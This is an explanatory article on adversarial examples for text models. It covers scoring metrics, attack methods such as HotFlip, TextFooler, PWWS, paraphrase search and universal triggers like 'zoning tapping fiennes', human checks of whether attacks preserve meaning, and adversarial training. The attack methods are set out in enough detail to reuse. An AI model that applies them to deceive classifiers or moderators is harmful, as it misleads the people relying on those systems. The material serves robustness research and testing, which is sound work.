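# Adversarial Examples as Tools for Explaining and Training Language-Processing Models

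## What is an adversarial example when the input is text?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err while the correct answer remains clear to a human. Usually, someone makes one by slightly changing an input that the model handles correctly. The idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify pictures by adding a pattern that people can hardly perceive. The same pattern could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for a software library of attacks on language models, shows a well-known example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after a tiny change to the pixels.

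Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use adversarial examples to find out what a model has learned and to train models. But any change to a sentence is visible, so the definition needs to change for text. How it should change depends on how a model handles words and on what counts as a correct answer.

### Words as numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The network combines these vectors layer by layer and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used one fairly small network with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and 50 numbers per token.

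In sentiment classification, the simplest of the tasks here, a model labels text as positive or negative. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of a model that correctly assigns "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive. The same model gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only a 0.18 probability of being negative, the correct label.

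The loss turns this into a single measure of error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, which is about 0.09 for the comedy and 1.7 for the drama. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss over many examples. To find which way to adjust them, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can compute the gradient for the input instead of the weights, and then change the input in a direction that raises the loss.

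### Three more tasks and their scores

In natural language inference, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport." That pair comes from SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Paid online workers read photo captions and wrote hypotheses for them. The score is accuracy, as it is for sentiment.

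In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by copying a stretch of text from a passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity" in a paragraph on meteorology. Answers get two scores, exact match and F1, which both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers. F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that are in the reference and the share of reference words that are in the prediction. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model outputs "monsoon trough", exact match is zero. F1 is about 67%, because both predicted words are in the reference but only two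 of the four reference words (not counting "the") are in the prediction. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts.

Models improved quickly on SQuAD 1.1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), they passed the human F1 score of 91.22 in September 2018 and had reached 95.38 by 2020. Much of the work on adversarial text started from doubt about whether a high F1 score means that a model can tell an answer from something that merely resembles one.

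Translation is harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced in 2002, compares the output with one or more human translations. It counts how many of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human version. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single human version. Without that cap, an output consisting of "the" seven times would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the result is 2 out of 7. With p₁ to p₄ for the four proportions over the whole test set,

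BLEU = BP · exp( ¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) ),

where BP is a penalty for output that is too short. If the output has c words and the human reference r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. Even a human translator scored only 0.3468 in Papineni and colleagues' test with four references, and 0.2571 with two, so a score means little without the test set behind it. It is also unreliable for single sentences. Metrics that are themselves neural networks, such as COMET, now do better in the field's annual comparisons, as *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) recounts. Much of the research on adversarial training for translation is older than that shift and reports BLEU.

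### Why text has no invisible change

An attack on an image works by making many tiny changes whose effects add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. In their best-known picture ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. To explain why such small changes are enough, they considered a part of the network that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, the attack shifts the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of values even though none of them moves by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with m at, say, 0.01, the sum shifts by roughly 10. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from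 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and altered pictures as seeming identical to the human eye.

None of this carries over to a sentence, because words are discrete. "Film" and "films" each have a vector, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from one to the other. A researcher can still change the vectors slightly, which is called an embedding-space perturbation and is useful in training, but the changed vectors may not match any text that a person could type. An input-space perturbation alters characters, words or whole sentences, so it produces real text, but a reader can generally see the change.

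The more serious problem is that a small edit to a text can change its meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse it, whereas dimming a pixel doesn't change what an image shows. So when an attacker changes one word and gets a different prediction, the model may have made a mistake, or the new prediction may be correct because the meaning changed.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define a successful adversarial example as one that meets the attacker's goal, such as a wrong label, and satisfies a set of constraints on the edit. They list four kinds of constraint: the edit should preserve the meaning, keep the grammar intact, leave most of the characters unchanged, and give readers no reason to suspect tampering. Which ones apply depends on the use. Good grammar matters for getting a copied essay past a plagiarism checker,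 but not for studying typos. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in the review line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." flipped the prediction of BERT, a widely used language model.

Many published attacks violate their own constraints. Morris and colleagues took two well-known methods that swap words for synonyms and asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' minimum of 4. In one case, the attack turned a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's prediction switched from positive to negative, which was a reasonable reading of the new text. When the researchers tightened one method's constraints to match human judgment, its success rate dropped from over 80% to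 under 20%. Similarly, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) points out that universal triggers, short word sequences that push a model towards one prediction when added to any input, can change the meaning of an inference example, in which case the model's new answer is correct.

An adversarial change must preserve the correct answer, but it need not preserve the meaning of the whole input. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, required only that a human would still judge the stated answer correct for the altered passage and question, and that the altered version stay close to the original. This allows a new sentence to be added to a passage, as long as it doesn't contradict the answer. Even replacing a word with a perfect synonym, however, can change the correct answer. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's,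 for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

Translation has no label to hold fixed. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes that an adversarial edit should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the output.

TextAttack's page gives a worked example of an attack on 200 film reviews. The model classified 157 of them correctly before the attack, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack found a successful edit for 128 of those 157, leaving 29 that the model still classified correctly. The after-attack accuracy is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

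### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can go wrong in two opposite ways when its input changes. One is oversensitivity, where its answer changes even though the meaning has not. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, give an example from question answering. The model answered 1,230 km when asked "How long is the Rhine?" but "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with two question marks. Doubling the question mark made about 3% of the model's correct answers wrong.

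Overstability is the reverse, where a model gives the same answer even though the meaning of the input has changed. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested for it by changing "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" and checking whether a technical-support chatbot gave the same reply.

The distinction can be confusing because overstability sometimes appears as a changed answer. Jia and Liang took a passage about the quarterback John Elway, who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and added a sentence about a Jeff Dean, who wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who had been 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model answered Elway before the addition and Dean after it. Jia and Liang class this as overstability, even though it looks like oversensitivity to an irrelevant addition, because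 the model failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

### Counterfactual examples

The Ubuntu edit is a counterfactual example, a minimally edited input whose correct answer differs from the original's, rather than an adversarial example in the strict sense. Madsen and colleagues note that some authors confuse the two, and distinguish them by whether the edit changes the correct label. A model that classifies "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive should still do so if the phrase becomes "the year's finest", but should switch to negative if it becomes "the year's worst and least unpredictable comedy".

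Kaushik and colleagues collected counterfactual examples by paying workers to rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment without making unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest", and 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The small network described above, trained on ordinary reviews, scored 79.3% on the originals and 55.7% on the rewritten ones, where guessing would give about 50%. BERT's accuracy dropped less on the reviews, but it fell by more than 30 points on inference pairs with a rewritten premise.

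A likely cause is the dataset artifact, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label without bearing on the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. Hypotheses alone should not reveal the label, but the classifier got 67% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses often used a negation when asked for a contradiction, so "nobody" or "never" predicts that label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in inference data that language models generated.

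### Explaining a model and training it

Ordinary test scores do not reveal an artifact like this, because the test data contain it too. This is the main reason to use altered inputs as explanations. A more familiar kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input word a score that estimates how much it contributed to a prediction. For "we never feel anything for these characters", one would hope to see most of the weight on "never". Madsen and colleagues found little agreement on how to check whether such scores reflect what the model computes. An adversarial example is much easier to check, because one only has to confirm that the prediction changed and the correct answer did not. However, it shows only that one edit breaks one prediction, and the search normally returns the most damaging edit, which may not be the one a researcher would most like to know about.

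Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, for example to choose which word to replace. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which is how Ribeiro and colleagues found the Rhine example.

The other use is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs or vectors altered to raise its loss, usually together with the unaltered ones. In early work on images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in their first comparison. Developers who want both improvements with text must first check that the labels are right, because an edit can change the correct answer, and keeping the old label would then train the model to give a wrong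 one.

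## How are adversarial inputs for text found?

A program that searches for adversarial examples proposes edits to a text, discards those that seem to break the constraints, and runs the model on the rest until a prediction changes. There are too many possible edits to try them all. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 400,000 ways to change one word of a 20-word review, and about 76 billion ways to change two. Attacks therefore differ mainly in how they choose which edits to try and how strictly they filter them.

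### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced a white-box attack that uses the gradient to estimate what each swap would do to the loss. They write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, in which the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the slope of the loss J for each entry, so to a first approximation

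change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

In a model that works with words, an entry affects the loss only through the word's vector. The slope for b is then the dot product g · e_b, where e_b is the vector for b and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) This gives

change in loss ≈ g · (e_b − e_a).

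Suppose g is (0.6, −0.4) and the current word's vector is (0.2, 0.5). Candidate A, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), differs from the current word by (0.4, 0.3), so the estimated increase is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Candidate B, with the vector (0.3, −0.6), differs by (0.1, −1.1), which gives a much larger estimate of 0.06 + 0.44 = 0.50. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues attack a word-based model, they also require a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new words. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. It is about 0.97 for A and −0.66 for B, so the attack excludes B and tries A.

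One forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give g for every position in the text. Estimating the effect of each swap then takes only a dot product, without running the model again. Measuring the effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for each of the 400,000 swaps.

The estimate can be wrong because the slope describes the loss only near the current vector, and swapping a word moves the vector further than that. Candidate A lies 0.5 away from the current word. If the loss curves downwards between them, with a second derivative of −1, the next term of the approximation is ½ × (−1) × 0.5² = −0.125, which cancels the whole estimated gain. Even a real increase may be too small to change the prediction. For the comedy review that a model rated positive with a probability of 0.91, the loss would have to rise from 0.09 to 0.69,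 its value at a probability of one half. The attack therefore has to run the model on the altered text to check whether the prediction changed.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) compared choosing synonyms by gradient estimates with choosing them by running the model, using the same synonym lists. On a film-review classifier, the gradient estimate lowered accuracy from 86.55% to 37.43%, while going through the words in order and running the model on each synonym lowered it to 10.00%. On a character-based news classifier, the gradient estimate did slightly worse than choosing synonyms at random.

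HotFlip uses beam search to find several swaps that work together. It scores all single swaps and keeps the b most promising altered texts. It then computes a fresh gradient for each text, extends them by another swap, and again keeps the best b. For r swaps, this takes on the order of b·r forward and backward passes. Measuring every swap exactly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. The search can still miss a pair of swaps that only works in combination, because neither looks promising by itself. Madsen and colleagues give the double negative as an example.

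Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly attacked a character-level news classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report on Soweto's 100th birthday changed the classifier's label from World to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence in the new label. Using a beam search of width 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of articles with at least 90% confidence.

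The attack found far fewer adversarial examples when it swapped whole words. Each replacement had to meet the similarity threshold and be the same part of speech as the original word, and the researchers did not replace stop words (very common words such as "the"). They found only 41 examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the model's classification of a review saying that "enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film.

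### Ranking and replacing words without gradients

An attacker who cannot see the gradients can run the model many more times instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the prediction, add the rise in the probability of the new label. Sort the words by this score and drop the stop words.
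2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among word vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The vectors come from earlier work that pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart.
3. Remove candidates with a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence. A separate network, called a sentence encoder, turns the old and new versions into vectors; discard the candidate if their cosine similarity is too low.
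5. Run the model on every version that is left. If any of them changes the prediction, return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise, keep the swap that lowers the correct label's probability most, and move on to the next word.

On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about one word in six and ran the model 166 times per review. The attack was much weaker when Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead of ranking them, leaving accuracy at 68.3%. Removing the sentence filter lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%, but made the substitutes worse. For example, TextFooler replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "spot" when the filter was on and with "mise" when it was off.

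Ren and colleagues' own attack, probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It chooses the best synonym for every word before deciding which word to replace first. For word i, ΔPᵢ is the largest drop in the correct label's probability that any of its synonyms causes. The saliency Sᵢ is the drop when an unknown-word marker takes the word's place. The attack ranks the words by

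scoreᵢ = ΔPᵢ · exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

and replaces them from the top until the prediction changes. Since saliency is a difference between two probabilities, the exponential usually varies little, and the drop often decides the order. A word with a saliency of 0.05 and a drop of 0.20 comes before one with a saliency of 0.30 and a drop of 0.10.

PWWS lowered the accuracy of the film-review classifier from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing only 3.81% of the words. It replaces names and numbers with items of the same type that are typical of other labels, rather than with synonyms. In one negative review, the only edit replaced a number in the reviewer's score of 1/10 with a 7, and the classifier then labeled the review positive with about 90% confidence.

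An attack can have a high success rate because its constraints are loose, not because it searches well. Jin and colleagues reported that their attack, TextFooler, did better than an earlier one that used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. But when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods against BERT with the same constraints, the genetic algorithm did better. It succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews under TextFooler's constraints, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search, and on 12.0% compared with 10.6% under much stricter constraints. TextFooler's reported advantage had come from looser constraints. However, its search needed only 77 model runs per review under the looser constraints, while the genetic algorithm needed more than 3,200.

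### Searching among paraphrases

Word swaps leave a sentence's structure unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues instead search paraphrases of the whole sentence for what they call semantically equivalent adversaries. Their program translates the sentence into Portuguese and French and then back into English. The translation models assign each possible paraphrase x′ of the original x a probability P(x′|x). The program collects likely paraphrases and runs the attacked model on them until one changes the prediction or the remaining ones score too low.

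The raw probability is a poor measure of whether a paraphrase is good. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share the probability and each gets only a little. Longer sentences also get lower probabilities, as Madsen and colleagues note. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

If the translation models return the original with probability 0.02 and a paraphrase with probability 0.01, the score is 0.5. For a longer sentence the probabilities might be 0.0002 and 0.0001, and the score would still be 0.5.

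To choose a minimum score, the researchers asked paid workers which paraphrases were equivalent to the original, then took the value that best separated these from the rest. That value was 0.0008, so a paraphrase can be more than a thousand times less likely than the original and still pass. One of the models they targeted answers questions about pictures. It answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when the question used the British spelling "colour". The search also produced "How color is tray?", which is ungrammatical and therefore not useful.

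Ribeiro and colleagues compared the search program with people who had ten attempts per input to fool the same models. Other workers judged whether the altered inputs kept their meaning. On picture questions, people produced a valid adversarial example 34% of the time and the program 36%. On film reviews, the figures were 25% and 26%. Having people choose from the program's five highest-scoring paraphrases worked best, with 45% on picture questions and 33% on reviews. The score evidently can place a usable paraphrase in the top five but does not reliably rank it first.

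The researchers compare that 33% with about 1.6% for HotFlip's word swaps, although the two attacks were tested on different classifiers. Extensions of both approaches search for single edits that work on many inputs, such as universal triggers and general replacement rules.

### Taking substitutes from language models

Language models can supply the substitutes too. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from their context, and several attacks use its predictions as candidates. These words tend to fit the sentence but can change its meaning. For example, "good" and "awful" both fit after "The food was".

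In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked at BERT's 30 most likely fillers for each masked word in news items. On average, the 30 included 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, hardly more than the 0.06 antonyms.

A newer method is to ask a chat model for an adversarial example. The prompt contains a description of the task, a labeled example, and a request for a misleading variant. This method doesn't require access to the attacked model's internals, but Dhole (2025) points out in *Adversarial Lens* that the resulting texts may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

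Dhole's alternative, published in December 2025, takes substitute words from the attention layers in the middle of a language model, where each layer refines the result of the one before. It reads these layers with the tuned lens, a small added layer trained so that the word probabilities it computes from a middle layer come close to those of the final layer. A middle layer's prediction is often a plausible word that later layers would have revised, and Dhole replaces the original word with it. Because this can break the grammar, a second version keeps the text up to the substitute and has the model write a new continuation.

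Dhole tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which supplied the substitutes and judged the results. The task was to pick the better of two arguments on a topic. Accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34 when the model had only a few examples in its prompt, and from 0.60 to 0.57 after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

The test set had 75 items, so these drops are about six items and two items. Results also varied a lot with the layer and the position of the substitute, and some settings raised accuracy. The effect is probably small partly because the method never checks whether a substitute fools the model, whereas TextFooler tries substitutes until one does. Dhole also describes no human check that the better argument was still better after the edit, which is a particular concern when the model rewrites the rest of the text.

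### Does the correct answer survive?

Automatic filters meant to catch edits that change the answer miss many of them. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps that PWWS had made in news items. Only 20.2% used a synonym that matched the word's sense in the sentence, while 75.4% used a synonym of some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would preserve the meaning, but WordNet also lists "urge" as a synonym. TextFooler's source of candidates did little better by this standard. A word's 30 nearest neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one.

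This test is strict because it treats any word missing from WordNet's synonym lists as a non-synonym. It also depends on a program to identify each word's sense. More importantly, a poor synonym may not change the correct label. A football report with a clumsy word in it is usually still about sport. Researchers have to ask people whether the correct label has changed.

The attacks' inventors usually had people check the altered texts, with encouraging results. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had two native speakers label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of inference pairs. The judges also rated the altered texts as highly similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues later asked people whether the meaning was preserved, the ratings were less favorable. They suspect that the wording of the question explains the difference, since people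 may call two sentences similar just because only a few words differ. When Ren and colleagues checked PWWS on film reviews, human accuracy fell from 98% to 93% for one set of texts and from 93% to 88% for another.

Later comparisons disagree about how good TextFooler's examples are. *Elephant in the Room*, a 2020 comparison of attacks, found TextFooler generally the best of those it tested, and its automatic similarity scores broadly matched human ratings. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that on a question-matching task, people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly, mostly because of bad synonyms such as "mechanised engineer".

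The largest of these checks covered nine attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original and altered reviews of up to 50 words, one at a time, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The attacks differed widely:

| Texts | Source of substitutes | Correctly labelled by people |
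|---|---|---|
| Originals | none | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | word vectors | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so readers could learn almost nothing about the original sentiment from the reviews altered by BAE and CLARE. A model that "fails" on such a text may be interpreting it correctly. The search makes this worse because it favours the changes that most reduce the probability of the originally correct label, and a word that reverses the meaning does that very effectively.

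TextFooler did much better on labels, yet the participants rated how well it preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. A sentence can evidently keep its sentiment even when much of its meaning changes. In inference, a smaller change can alter the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running". Replacing "kid" with the similar word "girl" in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral.

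Misspellings are safer in this respect, since readers can usually work out the intended word. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' test, people identified the topics of news articles with 87.49% accuracy when the text was clean and 85.71% when characters had been altered. However, misspellings are easy to spot, and Ren and colleagues object that a spell checker could remove them before the text reaches the model.

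People also notice word swaps. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. This matters to someone trying to get a fake review past a human moderator, but not to a researcher who only wants to know why a model fails.

Morris and colleagues found that stricter filters improve TextFooler's adversarial examples but eliminate most of its successful attacks. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4 out of 5. The word threshold reduced the success rate the most. On short film reviews, the attack succeeded 10.6% of the time with all the filters, 52.9% without the word threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

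Developers of test sets can also have people vote on the label of each example. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered test data for several language tasks, showed every example to five people and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. Altogether, its filtering steps discarded about 86% of the generated examples for sentiment and 87% for one inference task.

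## What do adversarial inputs reveal about what a model has learned?

An adversarial example can explain something about a model because it can be compared with the original text. When writing "colour" for "color" changes a model's answer, the spelling must be the cause, since nothing else differs. A feature attribution scores the words of one text without comparing it to another. Madsen and colleagues call explanations that compare two cases contrastive, and note that social scientists generally consider these more useful to people.

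Not every contrast is informative, though. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that uses HotFlip to show which word swaps would change a prediction. In the paper's example, a model rates a review ending "I would recommend it to anyone!" as positive, and replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" turns the prediction negative. This shows only that the model treats "inadequate" as a negative word, as it should.

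The same problem arises with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a model's decision to change. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that these explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, yet people find the explanations helpful and adversarial examples baffling. They attribute the difference to semantics, because the mathematics of the search doesn't determine whether a change means anything to a person. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out conditions under which popular methods for producing counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent.

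Madsen and colleagues add that researchers usually can't steer the search for adversarial examples, so it might return a change from "unpredictable" to "unforeseeable" and miss that the prediction also flips if a women's chess club becomes a men's chess club. They also knew of no study that had tested whether adversarial examples help people understand a model.

Tests of other explanations suggest that this shouldn't be taken for granted. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected over 2,100 responses from people who tried to predict a model's output, either on new inputs or on altered versions of inputs they had already seen. For text, none of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved both sorts of prediction. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a more demanding test, in which participants edit a text to lower the model's confidence. Either design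 would work for testing adversarial examples.

### From single edits to replacement rules

One flipped prediction may be a quirk of one sentence, so Ribeiro and colleagues turned their paraphrase attacks into search-and-replace rules that apply to many inputs. Suppose a model answers "What color is it?" correctly but "Which color is it?" incorrectly. Their program extracts the smallest change, What → Which, and generates versions that include the neighboring word or its part of speech, such as What color → Which color and What NOUN → Which NOUN.

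The program discards any rule that preserves the meaning less than 90% of the time according to its paraphrase score. What → Which fails this test because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, the program picks a small set R that maximizes

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · A(x, r(x)),

where S is the paraphrase score and A is 1 if rule r turns text x into a successful adversarial example, and 0 otherwise. Each text counts only once, through the best rule that breaks it. A rule that breaks 60 predictions therefore adds nothing if a chosen rule already breaks the same 60 with equally good paraphrases, and a rule that breaks 20 others is worth more. Finding the best set exactly is impractical, but adding the most valuable rule at each step guarantees at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible total.

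The rules suggest causes that single examples would not. In the model that answers questions about pictures, replacing "What NOUN" with "Which NOUN" broke 3.9% of the correct predictions. The training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", never "which". Replacing "color" with "colour" broke 2.2%, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to American spelling in the data. Together with two rules about contractions, such as replacing "Who is" with "Who's", these rules changed more than 10% of predictions.

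Replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% of a simple sentiment classifier's correct predictions wrong, and the reverse swap did the same to 1%. In all four published examples, "film" pushed the prediction towards positive and "movie" towards negative. For instance, the classifier labelled "Excellent film." positive and "Excellent movie." negative. It had apparently learned that the two words differ in sentiment, a hypothesis that can be checked in its training reviews.

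Ribeiro and colleagues then asked 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or NLP to write their own rules. The participants could edit examples, see the model's predictions and count the mistakes each rule caused. They could submit up to ten rules per task. Afterwards, they reviewed 20 of the program's rules and rejected those that changed the meaning.

| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
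|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions broken by experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Broken by program's rules that experts accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent checking the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The experts were still needed to screen the rules, since on picture questions they accepted fewer than nine of the 20 on average. One rejected rule, on → in, improves "What is on the background?" but turns "What is on?" into "What is in?" The study shows that people find more failures when a program proposes them, but it didn't test whether those people could then predict the model's behavior any better.

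The researchers also used the rules to repair the models. They applied the rules that at least 20 participants had accepted to the training data, then retrained each model on the original and altered texts. Before retraining, the rules turned 12.6% of correct predictions into errors on both tasks. Afterwards, the figure was 1.4% on picture questions and 3.4% on reviews. Error on unaltered data barely changed, going from 44.4% to 45.7% on picture questions and from 22.1% to 21.3% on reviews. Because the same rules produced both the new training data and the test, these results show that the models learned to handle those particular rewordings, but not whether they became less sensitive to wording in general.

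### One trigger for every input

Replacement rules only apply to texts that contain the right words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences that work on any input. Given a model f and a target label ỹ, they search for the trigger t that minimizes

E over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

the average loss for the target label when t stands in front of a text x. A low value means that the model confidently gives the attacker's label to most texts, whatever they contain.

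The search starts by putting a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It uses the same estimate as HotFlip, but averages the gradient over the batch and tries to lower the loss for the wrong label rather than raise the loss for the right one. For a trigger word with vector e and average gradient ḡ, the best candidates are the words whose vectors e′ give the lowest (e′ − e) · ḡ. The program tests the top 20 or so on the batch, keeps the best, and repeats with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

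For sentiment, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had barred the search from using sentiment words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allowed such words and used a language model to favor natural phrases. Its triggers, which included "irredeemably disgusting garbage", cut accuracy on positive sentences from 91% to as low as 4%. Even "bad bad bad" reduced it to 38%. The later attack is stronger and its triggers read better, but it reveals less about what the model has learned, because adding those words actually makes a review more negative.

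### What "nobody" shows about inference models

The most revealing results came from SNLI, where adding a single word before the hypothesis was enough to cause errors. Wallace and colleagues found such words using the gradients of two models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. They then tested the words on a third model that they had not used in the search, a version of the decomposable attention model with word vectors from the language model ELMo. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the words.

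| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | With ELMo vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

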